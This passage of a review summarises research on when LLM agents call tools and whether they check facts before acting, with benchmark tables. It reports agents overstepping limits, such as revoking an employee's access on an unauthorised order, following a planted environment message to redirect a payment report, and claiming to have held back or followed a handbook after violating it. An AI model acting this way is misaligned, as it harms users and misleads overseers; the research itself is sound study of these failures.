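- **Affordability.** This concerns a limited budget of calls. If the budget allows K calls, the best policy spends them on the K questions with the largest positive utility.

They tested seven models on six tasks, three with web search and three with a calculator. In the main one, the entity task, the model writes a paragraph about each of 500 names that came up in real ChatGPT conversations. A second language model splits the paragraph into claims and checks each on the web. The score is the share of correct claims.

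For "Sky Blue", GPT-OSS-120B wrote an accurate paragraph about the colour from memory and scored 1. After a search, it wrote about Coventry City, a football club with that nickname, and scored 0.58. The model didn't need the search, which had a utility of −0.42.

The table compares the three conditions with ideal choices, which take the better of the no-tool and forced-tool answers for each question. Percentages in brackets are the share of questions where the model called a tool.

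| Model and task | No tool | Forced tool | Free choice | Ideal choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, entity task | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-5.5, factual web questions | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.76 (11%) |
| GPT-5.5, multiplication | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 (66%) | 1.00 (1%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, entity task | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B, entity task | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |

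On the entity task, GPT-5.5 did no better when it chose whether to search than when it never searched. Forced search hardly changed its average either, because gains on some names offset losses on others. Forced search also had mixed effects on GPT-OSS-120B, improving 44% of the cases that needed help and worsening 32% of those that did not.

When the models were free to decide whether to call a tool, they sometimes overused it and sometimes underused it. GPT-5.5 used the calculator on 66% of the multiplication problems when 1% would have been enough, while Mistral never searched on the entity task, although searching every time would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83.

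The ideal scores are somewhat inflated, however, because they come from picking the better of two answers after seeing both scores, which also counts chance differences between the answers as gains. GPT-5.5 ran at a setting that makes its answers vary, so part of the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 may be due to chance. Chance may also account for some of the 32%, because an answer that already scores close to 1 can fall much further than it can rise. The fall in GPT-5.5's average from 0.65 to 0.57 on factual web questions is better evidence that searching can make answers worse, since it doesn't depend on choosing answers after seeing their scores.

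The researchers also acknowledge that three people checked the automatic fact-checking on only 100 responses, and that tight limits on context and answer length may have made tools look less useful than they are.

Models also handled budgets badly. When the prompt stated the price of a call and how many calls remained, most models made fewer calls as the price rose but still tended to overspend. When they had to work out how many calls remained, none controlled how many calls it made.

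### Predicting need and utility

A model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text, may contain information about whether it needs a tool. *To Call or Not to Call* trained small classifiers to predict need and utility from the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. It took the labels from the comparison of answers with a forced tool call and answers without the tool, and tested each classifier on questions it had not trained on.

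For GPT-OSS-120B on the entity task, the classifier scored 0.78 for need and 0.69 for utility, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across six models and the three search tasks, need was easier to predict than utility in 13 of the 18 combinations. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports higher scores for need, from 0.89 to 0.96 in six models.

The researchers' explanation is that need depends only on the model and the question, whereas utility also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it. The hidden state for "Sky Blue" couldn't indicate that the search results would be about football. Giving the classifier a description of the tool didn't reliably help, presumably because a description of a search engine doesn't specify what it will return for a particular name.

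Predicting when a tool is needed can still improve an agent's choices. When the classifier decided which questions GPT-OSS-120B should search for on the entity task, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.76, the same as with forced search but with 28% fewer searches. But predicting need helps little if the model can't use the tool properly. On arithmetic word problems with large numbers, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.18 without a calculator. When it could choose whether to use one, it did so on 97% of the problems and scored 0.02. The classifier raised that score only to 0.10, still below the score without a calculator.

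## Experiments on why models skip needed calls and make unneeded ones

A model that uses a calculator for an easy sum may have underestimated its own arithmetic ability, picked up a habit in training, or failed to act on information it already had. Researchers have tested all three explanations, mostly on maths problems, where a program can check the answers and researchers can easily test what a model can do without tools.

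*SMART* (2025), an early paper on tool overuse, attributed the problem to models' lack of self-knowledge. Models learn a lot from their training text, but nobody explicitly trains them to recognise their strengths and limits. As a remedy, *SMART* proposed a dataset of more than 3,000 questions whose worked solutions separate the steps that rely on knowledge from those that need a tool. Later studies measured what a model can do without tools and compared that with its tool calls.

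### Misjudged knowledge

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models maths problems and a Python interpreter. They first ran each problem eight times without the tool and classed it as easy for a model if at least half of the model's answers were right. On easy grade-school problems, the models made an average of 0.93 unnecessary calls per problem. This is the mean of three group averages: 0.53 for leading models, 0.86 for open models and 1.42 for models with extra reinforcement learning on tool use. GPT-5.2 made only 0.10 calls per easy problem, while ReTool-32B made 3.09. The group averages were only 0.05 to 0.15 calls higher on hard problems.

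Having Python available also lowered accuracy on the easy problems, by 3.3 to 14.5 percentage points in the three groups. Gemini 3's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 86.5% on easy problems but rose from 11.9% to 62.9% on hard ones. The smaller drops may be partly due to chance, because the same eight runs seem to have been used both to sort the problems by difficulty and to measure accuracy without Python, so lucky runs would have raised that accuracy on the easy problems. Some individual results also look wrong. Only 360 of the 1,319 problems counted as easy for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 1,092 for the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B, which suggests a fault in running or scoring the Claude model.

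To measure knowledge more finely, Zeng and colleagues had models answer each problem 1,024 times without tools and recorded the share of correct answers. The models did not make fewer calls as this share rose, as they would have if they judged their own ability well. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it got right more than 90% of the time unaided. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call on problems they got right less than 20% of the time. Python helped Qwen3-8B most on problems with an unaided score of 20% to 40%, and lowered its accuracy on those above about 80%.

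Zeng and colleagues conclude that models underestimate what they know on easy problems and wrongly believe they have found the answer on very hard ones. But they infer this from the models' behaviour, and a model that used Python out of habit, without estimating its own ability, could show the same lack of pattern.

Their training experiment doesn't establish the cause either. They paired solutions to the same problem, one with at most one call and one with many, and trained models to prefer the one with fewer calls. Calls fell by 22.7% for Qwen3-8B and 82.8% for ReTool-32B, and accuracy rose by about 1 and 3 points respectively. The result is useful, but this training would probably reduce calls whatever had caused them.

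### Rewards for the final answer alone

Many models learn to use tools through reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the final answer and rewards the model if it is right. Zeng and colleagues express the value of an attempt as a reward R for a correct answer, minus the cost of its calls multiplied by a weight λ. A call is then worth making if:

P(correct with the tool) − P(correct without it) > (λ/R) × extra cost of the call

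If the reward ignores cost, λ is zero and any gain in accuracy justifies a call. A call that raises the chance of a correct answer from 99.00% to 99.01% is worth making, however slow or expensive it is. A call that leaves that chance unchanged has no effect on the reward, so training doesn't discourage it.

The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the average. The example here applies two reward schemes to four attempts. The first scheme gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The second also deducts 0.05 per tool call from the reward for a correct answer, as Zeng and colleagues did in a later experiment.

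| Attempt | Reward for the answer only | Difference from average | Reward with a price on calls | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no calls | 1 | +0.5 | 1.0 | +0.6 |
| Correct, 2 calls | 1 | +0.5 | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| Correct, 6 calls | 1 | +0.5 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| Wrong, 2 calls | −1 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −1.4 |

Training with the answer-only reward reinforces the attempt with six calls as strongly as the one with none, but adding a penalty for each call makes it favour the one with none. If the model already gets a problem right more than 97.5% of the time, a call can't improve its accuracy enough to offset the penalty.

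If Python lowers accuracy on easy problems, even a reward based only on the answer should discourage its use there, yet the model still uses it. This may be because the training algorithm, DAPO, leaves out problems on which every attempt is correct. The model then learns mainly from problems it finds difficult, where Python often helps, and may carry the habit of using it over to easy ones.

During answer-only training, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem on competition mathematics. Some of the extra calls were probably useful, since its average accuracy on three sets of problems roughly doubled over the whole course of training. To find out how many were useful, Zeng and colleagues continued the training with a penalty on calls. Across the three sets, calls per problem fell from 5.1 to 1.7 for the 7B model (7 billion parameters) and from 2.8 to 1.1 for the 32B model. Average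 accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the 7B model and rose slightly for the 32B model, so most of the calls had added little.

This is stronger causal evidence than the comparison with unaided knowledge, because the researchers changed the reward and the models' behaviour then changed. It shows that rewarding only the answer can sustain tool overuse in these models, but not that it explains overuse in every model.

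Training a model on good examples seems to work less well than penalizing it for calls. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 6,000 examples that answered directly unless the model needed a tool. Its average number of calls per task rose slightly, from 0.94 to 1.00. The comparison with Zeng and colleagues is only suggestive, because they used different tasks and models.

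### Recognising the need and acting on it

A third explanation is that a model detects when it needs a tool but doesn't call it. Cheng, Fan and colleagues tested this in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and 817 factual questions with a search tool. They counted a model as needing the tool for a question if it got any of ten unaided attempts wrong. They then checked whether the model called the tool when it had the choice.

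The choice didn't match the need on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. The table divides these mismatches into skipped and unnecessary calls, as shares of all questions:

| Model | Arithmetic: skipped | Arithmetic: unnecessary | Factual: skipped | Factual: unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 17.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 18.7% | 23.1% |
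| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 15.9% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 20.1% | 12.7% |

A general tendency to call tools too often can't explain these results, because Qwen3-8B overused the calculator but underused search, and Llama 3.2 3B skipped the calculator on three quarters of the problems where it needed one.

The test of need is strict, however, because a model that gets a question right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts. Some of the skipped calls were therefore on questions the model would usually have answered correctly.

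To find out where the decision goes wrong, Cheng and colleagues used linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each number in a model's hidden state by a fitted weight, adds up the results and predicts "yes" if the total is high enough. They trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether the model would call it. The need probe worked fairly well on arithmetic and less well on factual questions, while the call probe worked well on both.

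They then compared whether the model needed a tool, what the need probe predicted just before the model began its reply, and what the model did. In both models they traced, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, by far the most common error was a wrong action despite a correct probe prediction. They call this the knowing-doing gap.

A further experiment allows minimum figures for the gap to be calculated. The researchers made the model follow the probe on questions the probe had not been trained on, forcing a call when the probe predicted one was needed and blocking calls otherwise. Any remaining mismatches are therefore the probe's errors. The last column, calculated from the full set of questions, gives the mismatch for a model that never calls a tool.

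| Model and questions | Free choice | Following the probe | Never calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, the probe was wrong on 9.4% of questions, so it must have been right in at least 77% of the cases where the model's choice was wrong. That minimum is 61% for Llama on arithmetic, but on factual questions it is 35% for Qwen and 45% for Llama. For arithmetic, these numbers support the claim that most errors arise between recognition and action, but they don't establish it for factual questions.

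The tracing itself found a majority on factual questions too, but it appears to have included the questions used to train the probe. There were fewer than 600 of those questions, and each hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so the probe could fit them almost perfectly and make recognition look better than it is.

The last column also weakens the Qwen arithmetic result. Never calling the calculator would have reduced the mismatch from 41.6% to 14.4%, so most of the improvement requires no information about individual problems. Llama's arithmetic result is the most convincing, because never calling would have slightly increased its mismatch.

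### What a probe can show

Extracting information with a probe doesn't prove that the model treats it as true or uses it. For example, a hidden state probably reflects how long a sum is, and models make more mistakes on long sums. A probe could predict mistakes from length alone, even if the model never used length to judge whether it needed help. The weaker results on factual questions fit this possibility, since the wording of a factual question gives little indication of its difficulty.

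*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* partly tests whether a probe for tool need detects more than task difficulty. The researchers trained one probe to detect need and another only to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, then used each to steer Qwen3-4B. At similar numbers of calls, accuracy was 84.8% with the need probe and 82.2% with the difficulty probe. However, the need probe was trained on more examples (900 rather than 600), and the researchers acknowledge that it may still depend on surface signs of difficulty.

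Cheng and colleagues got stronger evidence by changing the hidden state. Shifting it along the call probe's direction reversed 94.5% to 100% of the wrong decisions on arithmetic and 66.2% to 99.1% on factual questions, so that direction clearly affects whether the model calls a tool. They did not run this test on the need probe, because no output directly shows whether a model believes it needs a tool, and they describe the evidence from that probe as correlational.

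When Cheng and colleagues asked models, before each problem, whether they needed a tool, the answers poorly predicted actual need. Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" to every factual question. Yet Qwen3-8B went against its stated answer on only 2% of the arithmetic problems. This fits the explanation Zeng and colleagues propose, that the model misjudges its need and acts accordingly, whereas the probe results suggest that it recognises the need but fails to act. The statements aren't a neutral measure, though, since asking the question changed Qwen3-8B's decision on 49% of the arithmetic problems.

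In *To Call or Not to Call: Diagnosing Intrinsic Over-Calling Bias in LLM Agents*, a different paper from the one on need and utility, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose that models have a built-in preference for calling tools. In six small models, they identified internal features associated with calling and with not calling. When the two sets were equally active, the models still tended to call. Counteracting this preference raised accuracy on cases where the model should not call a tool by 4 to 17 points in five of the six models, and overall accuracy by up to 5 points.

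In their test, however, the alternative to calling a tool was usually to ask the user for missing information, such as the name of a song to play. A preference for calling over asking doesn't conflict with the many skipped calculator calls that Cheng and colleagues found.

### Why studies disagree about unnecessary calls

The high rates of unnecessary calls in these experiments seem to contradict *ToolFailBench*, where most models made almost none. The studies differ in their instructions, questions and definitions of an unnecessary call.

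| Study | Instruction about tools | Questions that needed no call | Unnecessary calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ToolFailBench* | Answer conceptual questions directly | Concepts the tools cannot look up | At most 1.6% of questions for 17 of 19 models |
| Paturi and colleagues | None | Simple facts outside the tool's function | 2.4% to 76% of questions |
| Cheng and colleagues | Free choice | Arithmetic the model got right ten times out of ten | 14% to 45% of questions |
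| Zeng and colleagues | Free choice | Grade-school maths the model usually gets right | 0.09 to 3.09 calls per problem |
| *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* | Neutral | Tasks designed to be easy | 1,482 calls on 750 tasks for Llama 3.3 70B |

An instruction vaguer than the rule in the *ToolFailBench* prompt may have much less effect. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, telling models to use tools "only if necessary" hardly changed their behaviour. But instructions don't explain everything. Llama 3.1 8B called a tool on 98% of the *ToolFailBench* controls despite the explicit rule, while in Cheng and colleagues' test it called one on only 14% of the arithmetic problems it could reliably solve.

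The choice of questions probably matters just as much. A stock-price tool can't explain what a bond is, whereas a calculator can do an easy sum, and calling it is unnecessary only because the model could do the sum itself. That is how GPT-5.5 could use a calculator on most multiplication problems without needing it, while its smaller relative GPT-5.4-Mini made no unnecessary calls in *ToolFailBench*. Still, models sometimes call unsuitable tools too. In a standard test cited by Zeng and colleagues, when none of the tools was relevant, leading models still called one about 20% of the time, and open models 37.5% of the time.

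The studies also define need differently. *ToolFailBench* decides in advance whether a call is needed and uses the same answer for every model, while Cheng and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues judge need by each model's own performance. Zeng and colleagues also count calls rather than questions, so one problem with five calls counts as much as five problems with one call each.

*OverAct* (2026) instead counts a call as excess if it goes beyond what the user's request requires. In a sample of 100 runs that people reviewed, most of the 340 excess calls were exploratory look-ups closely related to the request. Different models also tended to make the same excess calls. For an average pair of models, 76% of the tools that either called in excess were called in excess by both. This overlap suggests a common cause, perhaps that tools related to a request seem relevant even when the task doesn't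 need them.

The low and high rates can therefore both be correct, because a model may follow a clear rule about definitions and still use a calculator for sums it could do without one.

### Larger models and other tasks

Most of the evidence about internal causes comes from models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues repeated their probing on Llama 3.1 70B and could again predict from the hidden state both whether a tool call was needed and whether the model would make one. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles in the final layers, as in the smaller models. This is consistent with a gap between recognizing that a call is needed and making it, but doesn't prove one, because probes with unrelated directions can still make similar predictions. The researchers didn't report tracing individual errors in the 70B model, so it's unclear whether most of its errors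 arise at the same stage as in the smaller models.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports a more visible gap in Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers told the model to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%, because it often wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call. The problem may be in following the required format rather than in deciding whether to call a tool.

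Outside researchers can't probe the hidden states of leading commercial models, so the evidence about them comes from their behaviour. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested four such models (GPT-5.4, Grok 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5) on 90 questions, with and without search results. When a model had answered correctly without search and the results pointed to a different answer, it switched to that answer in 33% to 40% of cases. These estimates are rough, because the samples were small and each condition had only one run, but they suggest that tools may lower accuracy on easy questions by leading a model to replace its own correct answer with a wrong one from the results.

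How well each explanation applies to everyday agents depends on the task. Any model needs tools to issue a refund, so a mistaken view of its own arithmetic or general knowledge wouldn't explain why an agent skips the eligibility check. The reward explanation applies more directly. If the agent refunds C2 without checking and C2 happens to be eligible, it receives the full reward when only the final result counts. A penalty for every call could make this worse, because the agent would then score higher by skipping the check, unless the reward also treats the check as part of the task.

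## Workplace simulations that test whether agents check before they act

An agent that issues refunds or closes accounts has to check the relevant facts first, and not act if they rule the action out. Researchers test this in simulated workplaces, where the agent receives a request, a set of records and tools that can change those records.

### How SafeActBench works

The duplicate refund comes from work by Lin and colleagues, whose benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases in six fields: customer service, engineering, law and finance, research assistance, smart homes and healthcare. The cases fall into five settings, of which all but the first are interactive:

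| Setting | Cases | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Static judgment | 86 | Allow, block or defer one proposed action |
| Justified non-action | 175 | Find out why it should not act, then stop |
| Single action | 131 | Establish every required fact, then take one correct action |
| Chain of actions | 132 | Take two or more actions in order, using the actual results of earlier ones |
| Branching actions | 132 | Take actions of which some can come in any order and others depend on earlier results |

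In the interactive settings the agent has to find the facts itself. A typical case requires about six look-ups, and the longest requires 17.

An evidence ledger lists each fact the agent has established so far, with the tool call that returned it and the record it describes. After the run, a fixed program replays the trajectory and checks, at each consequential action, whether the ledger already contained every required fact about the right record. It also checks the tool, the arguments and any values carried over from earlier actions. A single fault fails the whole case, so a correct refund counts as a failure if the ledger has no entry for the charge's eligibility when the refund goes through.

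The program accepts different orders of look-ups and equivalent facts from other tools. Human reviewers examined 300 actions from agents' runs and disagreed with its verdict on five. Deciding which facts an action requires is harder. Two annotators working independently agreed on whether a fact was necessary in 93% of 813 judgements, and all the annotators belonged to the research team. The program may therefore count some actions as premature only because the agent did not look up a fact that a sensible clerk would also have skipped.

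### Results for ten model and harness pairs

Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in the harness associated with its model family and in a shared one built with the Inspect framework. They ran every case three times. The last column below shows how often the agent acted before the evidence was complete, as a share of the single-action runs in which it acted.

| Model and harness | Static judgment | Justified non-action | Single action | Chain | Branching | Acted too early |
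|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.7% | 63.4% | 60.3% | 60.6% | 65.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, Inspect | 96.5% | 58.9% | 54.2% | 59.1% | 61.4% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 96.5% | 65.7% | 52.7% | 58.3% | 64.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Inspect | 94.2% | 59.4% | 47.3% | 55.3% | 60.6% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 96.5% | 49.1% | 61.1% | 65.2% | 59.1% | 38.9% |
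| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inspect | 83.7% | 56.0% | 49.6% | 56.8% | 50.8% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 91.9% | 72.6% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 53.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Inspect | 94.2% | 67.4% | 60.3% | 54.5% | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 97.7% | 34.3% | 32.1% | 12.1% | 34.1% | 66.9% |
| GLM-5.2, Inspect | 77.9% | 44.0% | 31.3% | 22.0% | 41.7% | 46.3% |

Scores on static judgments reached 97.7%, but no pair scored above 61.1% on single actions. The main fault was acting too early, which happened in 37.0% to 66.9% of the single-action runs in which the agent acted. When agents acted after gathering all the evidence, nine of the ten pairs succeeded at least 93% of the time, and the tenth, DeepSeek in Inspect, succeeded 83.3% of the time.

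That high success rate comes from cases where the action was right. An agent that read everything and then always acted would have scored just as well, so the rate doesn't show that agents use evidence to decide *whether* to act.

In the non-action cases, agents most often failed by stopping before they finished investigating, which happened in 21.7% to 62.9% of runs. They tried to take a forbidden action much less often. The published rates imply that this happened in at most 7% of these runs for eight of the pairs, and in at most 18.3% for the worst pair. A run also fails if the agent reports the wrong final label. In one run, Claude fully investigated a refund request and issued no refund, but failed because it reported the request as blocked instead of deferred.

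This strictness probably explains part of the gap between judging and acting. On the same 100 single-action cases, three pairs judged a proposed action correctly 95% to 99% of the time when given the complete evidence, but completed only 28% to 52% of the tasks themselves. In a separate test, agents had to look up the evidence for a proposed action and were scored only on their decision to allow, block or defer it. The eight pairs with enough data decided correctly 72.7% to 94.9% of the time. Agents can often find enough evidence to decide correctly, but they do much worse when they must also construct the action and establish every fact on the list.

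In tasks with several actions, an agent also risks stopping halfway. Claude Opus 5 had to submit a compliance report, archive the receipt, create a deadline task and close the filing. It completed the first three actions correctly and passed each result on to the next step. The simulator then rejected the closure because the ledger contained no entry from the required legal rule, but the model had already submitted the report.

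The harness also affected scores, and the direction varied by model. On the 570 interactive cases, DeepSeek scored 4.4 percentage points higher in its own harness than in Inspect, while GLM scored 6.8 points lower. The other three models scored slightly higher in their own harnesses, but those differences could be due to chance.

GLM had almost the same success rate on single actions in ZCode and Inspect, but it failed in different ways. In ZCode, it acted too early in 66% of all runs and took no action in 1%. In Inspect, it acted too early in 29% and took no action in 37%.

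### When a decisive record is missing

Lin and colleagues tested how agents respond to evidence by making one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 single-action cases. They ran DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen in their own harnesses. Without the record, the agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often, but they still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs.

In 65 of the 66 runs in which an agent acted without the record, the agent had already called the tool that should have supplied it. This doesn't prove that the agent noticed the record was missing, since it may have asked the tool about something else.

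The researchers then tried several changes to the task, with the record still unavailable. These are the numbers of runs in which the agent acted, out of 43:

| Condition | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record missing, nothing else changed | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Evidence package: the agent receives the relevant tool responses together | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Requester's claim: the requester says the missing record has been checked and is satisfactory | 6 | 10 | 6 |
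| Urgency: the task includes a general request to hurry | 18 | 18 | 23 of 42 |
| Warning: the system instructions state that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |

The evidence package clearly reduced action only for Qwen. The effects of urgency and the explicit warning could be due to chance for all three models. Adding irrelevant records to the package led agents to make about one more look-up per run but did not clearly change how often they acted.

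The requester's claim had the largest effect. Surprisingly, agents acted less often when the requester assured them that all was well. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents respond more to a conflict between a claim and the records than to missing evidence alone. The claim may instead have drawn attention to the missing record. Either way, a remark about the specific record worked better than a general warning about missing evidence. Some runs without an action ended in invalid output, so not all of them were correct refusals.

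### Skipped checks behind correct results

SafeActBench relies on hand-written lists of required facts, whereas *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) derives its checks from a company's policy. It uses the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer and the agent must follow written rules. One rule allows a customer to cancel a booking within 24 hours of making it. In several runs, the customer said they had booked that morning, and the agent cancelled the flight without looking up the booking date. The customer was telling the truth, so the final database was correct and the run passed.

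Rabinovich and colleagues call this a near miss, and detect it as follows:

1. A language model turns the written policy into "guard" code, which specifies what to look up before each kind of state-changing call.
2. For every such call in a finished run, the detector executes the matching guard code.
3. When the guard code looks up a fact, the detector searches the earlier part of the trajectory for the same look-up or another that gives the same information.
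4. If it finds neither, it records a near miss.

Six models each attempted 50 tasks four times. Among the successful runs with at least one state-changing call, 8% to 17% contained a near miss, depending on the model.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) applies the same idea to individual calls. In a plain agent's successful runs, 25.4% of state-changing calls in the airline tasks and 47.6% in the retail tasks lacked a required look-up. The rate in telecom was zero, but the test there could hardly detect a difference between agents. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from *Near-Miss*, because they count calls rather than runs and come from different experiments.

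Many agents don't open the policies they need. Across 6,750 runs of the simulated healthcare workflows in *CHI-Bench* (2026), agents read an average of 29.3% of the policies each task required. Reading more of them didn't guarantee success. Agents had read 18.5% of the required policies in runs that failed because they broke a policy, but 66.4% in runs that failed because they made up information.

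An operator can't find the skipped checks by reading the agent's closing message. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must follow a long company handbook, describes agents that skip a check and continue as if it had succeeded. In nearly every failed run, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had violated.

### Whether a good outcome excuses a skipped check

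It is reasonable to object that an action with a good outcome is not a failure. The customer received the refund they were owed, nobody lost money, and the agent saved time. Customer service staff also take some statements on trust. If an agent can get the right result with fewer look-ups, a benchmark that fails it for skipping them may reward unnecessary checks.

But as with the unchecked refund, the next case may be different. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a patient who books a clinic appointment and mentions being a Gold member, which entitles them to a discount. Nearly all the agents accepted this without looking up the membership. The discount is correct if the patient is a Gold member, but anyone else can get it by making the same claim.

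Outcome scores barely reflect this risk when false claims are rare. Suppose 2% of refund requests are ineligible and an agent approves all of them unchecked. A test with 50 requests would contain one ineligible request on average, so the agent would score about 98%. Over 10,000 requests, it would issue 200 wrong refunds, and more if customers noticed that it wasn't checking. *Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, argues more generally that outcome-only benchmarks can miss unsafe tool use and broken rules, and proposes checking the agent's whole trajectory against its instructions.

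Lin and colleagues also found direct evidence that this luck does not always last. In 22 of their single-action cases, they changed a field in one record so that the action was no longer permitted. In the three models' own harnesses, agents acted 54.5 to 70 percentage points less often than before, so they usually responded to the change. But when the researchers ran these cases in Inspect, DeepSeek and GLM still acted in about a quarter of them.

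The objection holds for look-ups that could not have changed the decision. The refund eligibility check could have changed it, because the agent can't know in advance that the answer will be yes. Skipping a check therefore matters more when the check would often have come back negative, and when nobody can undo the action.

### Failures to hold back

SafeActBench mainly measures whether the agent gathered the evidence. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what an agent does when it should not go ahead. It has 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version in which the agent should act and one in which it should hold back. The two versions differ in a single detail of the instruction, the tools or the data. An agent succeeds on a pair only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses.

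The reasons to hold back range from a missing detail in the request to conflicting records. Some are visible immediately, while the agent discovers others only by using its tools. To pass, the agent must explicitly refuse or ask for clarification without having taken the critical action.

The 17 models got both versions right in at most 59.5% of pairs. On average, they succeeded in 80.6% of the cases where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should not. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better when it should not act (79.0%) than when it should (76.5%). Pairs with conflicting evidence were the hardest, with an average success rate of 28%, and pairs where the agent lacked a suitable tool were the easiest, at 67%.

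Possible side effects didn't make agents more cautious. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that involved changing something and 61.8% of the tasks that only required a report.

The runs in which the agent should have held back ended in four ways:

| Result | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent withheld the action and refused or asked for clarification | 59.9% |
| It withheld the action but did not explain why | 17.8% |
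| It went ahead without objection | 19.7% |
| It took the action and then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

In 17.8% of the runs, the agent failed the test without taking the action it should have avoided. The 2.6% are the most serious because the agent gives the user a false assurance about an action that has already happened. In a related pattern, seven models cancelled a flight before they detected that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

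When the reason to stop appeared only during the run, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned it, so the agent had the information in its context but continued anyway. These numbers are somewhat rough because each model attempted each task once, and language models both generated the tasks and judged the replies. Three people checked 100 pairs and rated 94% to 98% of them as well designed.

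The same thing happens in software work. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 real reports of bugs that had already been correctly fixed in the code. The agents should have changed nothing except, perhaps, tests and documentation, but the five models tested made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect. This table gives the share of cases in which the agent correctly left the code alone:

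| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| First reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| First reproduce the bug; if it is gone, say so and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

With each of the last two instructions, Sonnet realised in about 80% of runs that someone had already fixed the bug. It left the code alone much more often when the instruction presented leaving it alone as acceptable. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents have a bias towards action, probably because most of their training tasks require a change.

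In a second experiment, the researchers applied a faulty fix to 150 of the bugs, so the agent did need to change the code. Given the bug report alone, Sonnet left the faulty code untouched in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 Mini in 77.3%. Both models edited broken code less often than correct code. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the faulty fixes came from bugs that a weaker model had failed to solve. Even so, a simple urge to act can't explain this result, and the agents seem to have had trouble telling a finished repair from a half-finished one. The instruction that worked best on correctly fixed code raised the share of faulty code left untouched to 81.3% for Sonnet and 93.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

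Pressure can also come from a message in the workplace itself. In one *HANDBOOK.md* task, an agent reads a message from someone who orders an employee's removal without the authority to do so. The agent should wait and refer the matter to a person. In every trial the researchers examined, GPT-5.5 retrieved every fact it needed to decide correctly, but still revoked the employee's access, requested their final pay, announced the departure to colleagues and updated the staff list.

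*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes agents that finish a job correctly, then damage it when someone falsely accuses them of a mistake, even though the evidence supporting the work is still available. They damaged work they had just completed more often than earlier work backed by saved evidence. The harness affected both how often this happened and the way it happened.

### Stale and misleading information

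An agent may also look something up and get a false answer. *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) introduced EnvTrustBench, which tests whether agents verify what they read before acting on it. In one example, a user asks an agent to upload a payment report to a specific address. A message in the environment states that this address is out of date and recommends another. The agent could confirm that the original address still works, but it uploads the report to the recommended one.

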